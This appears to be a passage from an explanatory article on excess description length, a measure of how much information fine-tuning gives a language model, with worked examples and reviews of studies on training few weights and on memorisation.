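Most developers don't have a model with a known historical cutoff, so they need a way to examine gains in ordinary models. Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL), which testers can calculate from the losses on a training run and a test set. EDL estimates how many bits of information from the training answers improved the model's predictions on new questions. Donoway and colleagues expect it to be low when fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has and high when fine-tuning teaches a new one.

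### Sending the answers one at a time

EDL counts loss in bits, the same unit that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use for program length. If the model gives an answer a probability of 1/8, sending that answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Suppose a sender has a set of questions with answers, and a receiver has only the questions. Both have the same base model and training program.

1. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with the same model.
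2. Both train their copies on that question and answer, so the copies stay identical.
3. The sender encodes the next answer with the updated model, and they go on until the receiver has every answer.

This is sequential coding, which statisticians also call prequential coding. The total message length is the sum of the losses on the first pass through the data. Later passes add nothing, because the receiver already has the answers and can run those passes itself.

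Not all of these bits improve the model, since some answers are unpredictable however much it learns. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n* · *L*(test).

Here ℓ is the loss on answer *y*ᵢ to question *x*ᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*(test) is the final model's average loss on a test set. Suppose four answers have first-pass losses of 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits. The message encoding these answers takes 7 bits. Encoding four new answers with the final model would take 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits, so the EDL is 7 − 2 = 5 bits.

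*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier use of this sum, by Voita and Titov in 2020, to study what linguistic information a model's internal states contain. Another predecessor, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach. Testers rarely know that loss, but they can measure the final test loss.

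### Random answers, decisive examples and rare questions

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with several simple cases, including one in which the answers are random. If each answer is one of eight equally likely options, 100 answers take 300 bits to encode. Each new answer still takes 3 bits with the trained model, so the EDL is zero, even if the model has memorised all 100.

In another case, one example shows which rule applies. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them answers "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" then takes 3 bits to send and rules out the other seven rules. If the remaining rule predicts every later answer, the final test loss is zero and the EDL is 3 bits. The model can use that rule on thousands of questions, so a very small EDL can accompany a very large gain.

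Donoway and colleagues say one example can contribute at most the logarithm of the number of possible answers, or 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. That limit holds on average, but a single surprising answer can exceed it, as this one does.

A third case is a rule that matters only for rare questions. If it saves 4 bits per answer but applies to only 1% of questions, it lowers the average test loss by 0.04 bits. An update about a rare disease could therefore greatly help the doctors who need it but barely change the EDL.

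### Growth curves for elicitation and teaching

To distinguish elicitation from teaching, Donoway and colleagues look at how the EDL per example changes as the training set grows. They expect it to fall from the start in elicitation, because the first few examples supply most of what the model needs. In teaching, they expect it to rise while the model is still learning the parts of the new ability, then fall once further examples are redundant.

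Their model of teaching is a task with *K* separate concepts. Each training example covers one concept at random, and the model saves Δ bits on every later question about a concept it has met. The expected EDL per example is then about

(*K*Δ/*n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)].

With 100 concepts worth 10 bits each, the training set supplies an average of 0.5 bits per example after 10 examples, 3.0 after 179 and 1.0 after 1,000. This average always peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept.

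The curve for a task with three concepts would therefore peak at about five examples. A tester whose smallest training set had ten examples would see only the fall and might call it elicitation, even if all three concepts were new. In this model, the size of the task changes the curve's scale but not its shape. A falling curve shows only that the fine-tuned model needed few examples, not that it already had the ability.

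Learning the answer format complicates the curve further. Suppose the format accounts for 2 bits of loss per answer and takes 10 examples to learn, while the ability accounts for 4 bits and takes 1,000. If both losses fall linearly, as Donoway and colleagues assume for simplicity, the EDL per example changes as follows.

| Training examples | EDL per example (invented case) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 bits |
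| 10 | 1.0 bits |
| 70 | 0.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 2.0 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.2 bits |

The first peak comes from learning the format, and the second from learning the ability. Someone who stopped at 70 examples would see a falling curve and miss the later teaching of the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

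### Why the average should not be negative

A measure of absorbed information ought not to fall below zero. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL doesn't, on average, under three assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one population of questions.
- The test set is a separate sample from the same population.
- On average, no update raises the model's expected loss on that population.

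The proof relies on the fact that the model has not yet trained on an example when the program records its first-pass loss. The expected loss on that example is therefore the same as on any new question, *L*(θᵢ₋₁). If θ\* is the final model, the expected EDL is

Σ E[*L*(θᵢ₋₁) − *L*(θ\*)].

By the third assumption, the final model is on average at least as good as each earlier one, so every term is zero or more.

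Real fine-tuning can break these assumptions. Too many passes through a small dataset can raise the loss on new questions. Many of the studies of new facts also give each fact in several wordings, so the examples are not independent. Suppose a new fact takes 4 bits in its first wording and 1 bit in its second, but questions about other facts still take 4 bits each. Each fact then contributes 4 + 1 − (2 × 4) = −3 bits.

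### The effect of the training method

EDL also depends on details of training that have little to do with the data. In the earlier example, four answers had an EDL of 5 bits. Say the base model's loss was 3 bits on each. If the program puts all four in one batch, it records every loss before the first update. The losses then sum to 12 bits instead of 7, and the EDL is 10 bits, even if the final model is equally good. A low learning rate can have a similar effect because the early losses stay high for longer.

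Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently methods learn, and advise testers to keep the method fixed when they compare models or tasks. That is sensible, but an EDL of 5 bits then describes a whole training run, not just the dataset. Their analysis covers only training on example answers, so reinforcement learning would need a different version.

### Tests on real models

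Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a small model called TinyStories-1B. The experiments produced the two predicted growth curves. Shuffling the answers among the questions reduced EDL almost to zero.

Their most informative experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured EDL on a task that needed the skill. Teaching the skill first turned the teaching curve into an elicitation curve and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. The earlier training must have caused the change, so EDL depends on prior knowledge, at least for skills of this kind.

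*Bits That Count* reports both patterns on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

### Training a hundred randomly chosen weights

Limiting how many of a model's weights can change also limits how much it can learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) compares a pre-trained model, a copy with all its weights fine-tuned, and copies in which only a small number of randomly chosen weights are trained. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned copy. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

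An S-shaped logistic curve fits the share of the gap recovered as a function of the number of trained weights. The same kind of curve fits results for different subjects, answer formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. Specifying which weights were chosen adds very few bits, because a short random seed can reproduce the choice. 100 weights therefore can't store a long list of facts, and a large gain must depend heavily on what the model had already learned.

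But "up to half" describes the best cases, and the gap is measured from a model with no fine-tuning. Part of the gap may come from learning the format, which takes few bits. A short new rule would also fit in 200 bytes, which is the same difficulty that arose with short programs.

The number of changed weights can also be a misleading measure of information. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of the weights to zero matched full fine-tuning in its largest models, which had up to 8 billion weights. In an 8-billion-weight model, that is up to 4 million weights, and specifying which 4 million to delete could take about 50 million bits, or 6 megabytes. Here the information is in the choice of weights, whereas in the NeurIPS experiments the choice was random.

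The training method also matters. Morris and colleagues trained an adapter with only 13 trainable numbers and got 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, but 83% with example solutions. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. They suggest that a written solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is right, and that the model uses up its limited capacity on them. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, but that bit is about what the test measures. Testing only with example solutions would have underestimated how much ability 13 numbers can bring out.

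The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in their results table, which takes the figure from another study. On the harder MATH-500 problems, training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, while training all the weights raised it to 78.2%. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance. Qwen's earlier exposure to similar problems may explain some of this difference, so how many trained numbers a model needs probably depends on its pre-training as well as on the task.

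### Memorised facts with an EDL of zero

The skills in these experiments have rules that apply to many questions, but a model update often contains facts that don't follow from one another. Suppose a model trains on the birthplaces of 1,000 invented people, each of whom comes from one of 16 equally likely towns. It already knows the format and the list of towns. Learning one answer doesn't help with the next, so each takes 4 bits on the first pass, for a total of 4,000 bits. After more passes, the model has memorised all the answers, and the EDL depends entirely on the test.

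| Test questions | Final test loss | EDL (invented case) |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Other people, after the model has become overconfident | 6 bits | −2,000 bits |
| The same people, in new wording | 0.1 bits | 3,900 bits |

On questions about other people, the result is the same as for random answers. The model has learned 1,000 new facts, but none of them improves its predictions about anyone else.

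The gene codes that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught a Llama model are a real example of nearly independent facts. Training on 400 codes helped with very few of the withheld ones, so an EDL calculated on the withheld codes would probably be small. Much of it might come from the format, since every code is "GO:" followed by seven digits. The EDL would then include the format but leave out the codes the model learned.

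The third row is closer to what a company wants to know about an update. It also fits Donoway and colleagues' task with *K* concepts, where the training and test questions draw on the same concepts and the total EDL approaches *K*Δ. To measure uptake of facts this way, testers have to treat those facts as the whole population and ask about them again in new wording. Even then, the base model may already have stored a fact that has a high first-pass loss.

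When the facts are independent, a positive EDL on held-out questions is evidence of reuse, provided that the model had already learned the format and the usual range of answers. Deeb and Roger recovered suppressed dates by retraining on other dates, and the suppressed dates would probably have shown a positive EDL.

Other measures do include memorised facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate what a model stores about a particular dataset from what it learns about the process that produced the data. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, and found that GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li put the limit at 2 bits per weight for facts such as the capital of the United States.

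*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower capacity, about 0.78 bits per weight, for models trained on random labels. EDL should average zero on such labels, so the two measures can give very different results for the same training run.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapter capacity at 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight. If the lower figure also holds for much larger models, GPT-3's 4.7-million-weight adapter could store about 1.2 megabytes of unrelated facts and still have an EDL near zero on held-out questions.

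For a skill, a large EDL on new problems is reasonable evidence that the training data supplied a lot of useful information, provided the model had already learned the format and the comparison runs used the same training method. A small EDL is harder to interpret, even when the score rises. In Mehri and Schütze's relabelling experiment, the labels were new, but an ideal learner's EDL would be only the 6.9 bits needed to match animals to continents, which is as small as one would expect from elicitation.
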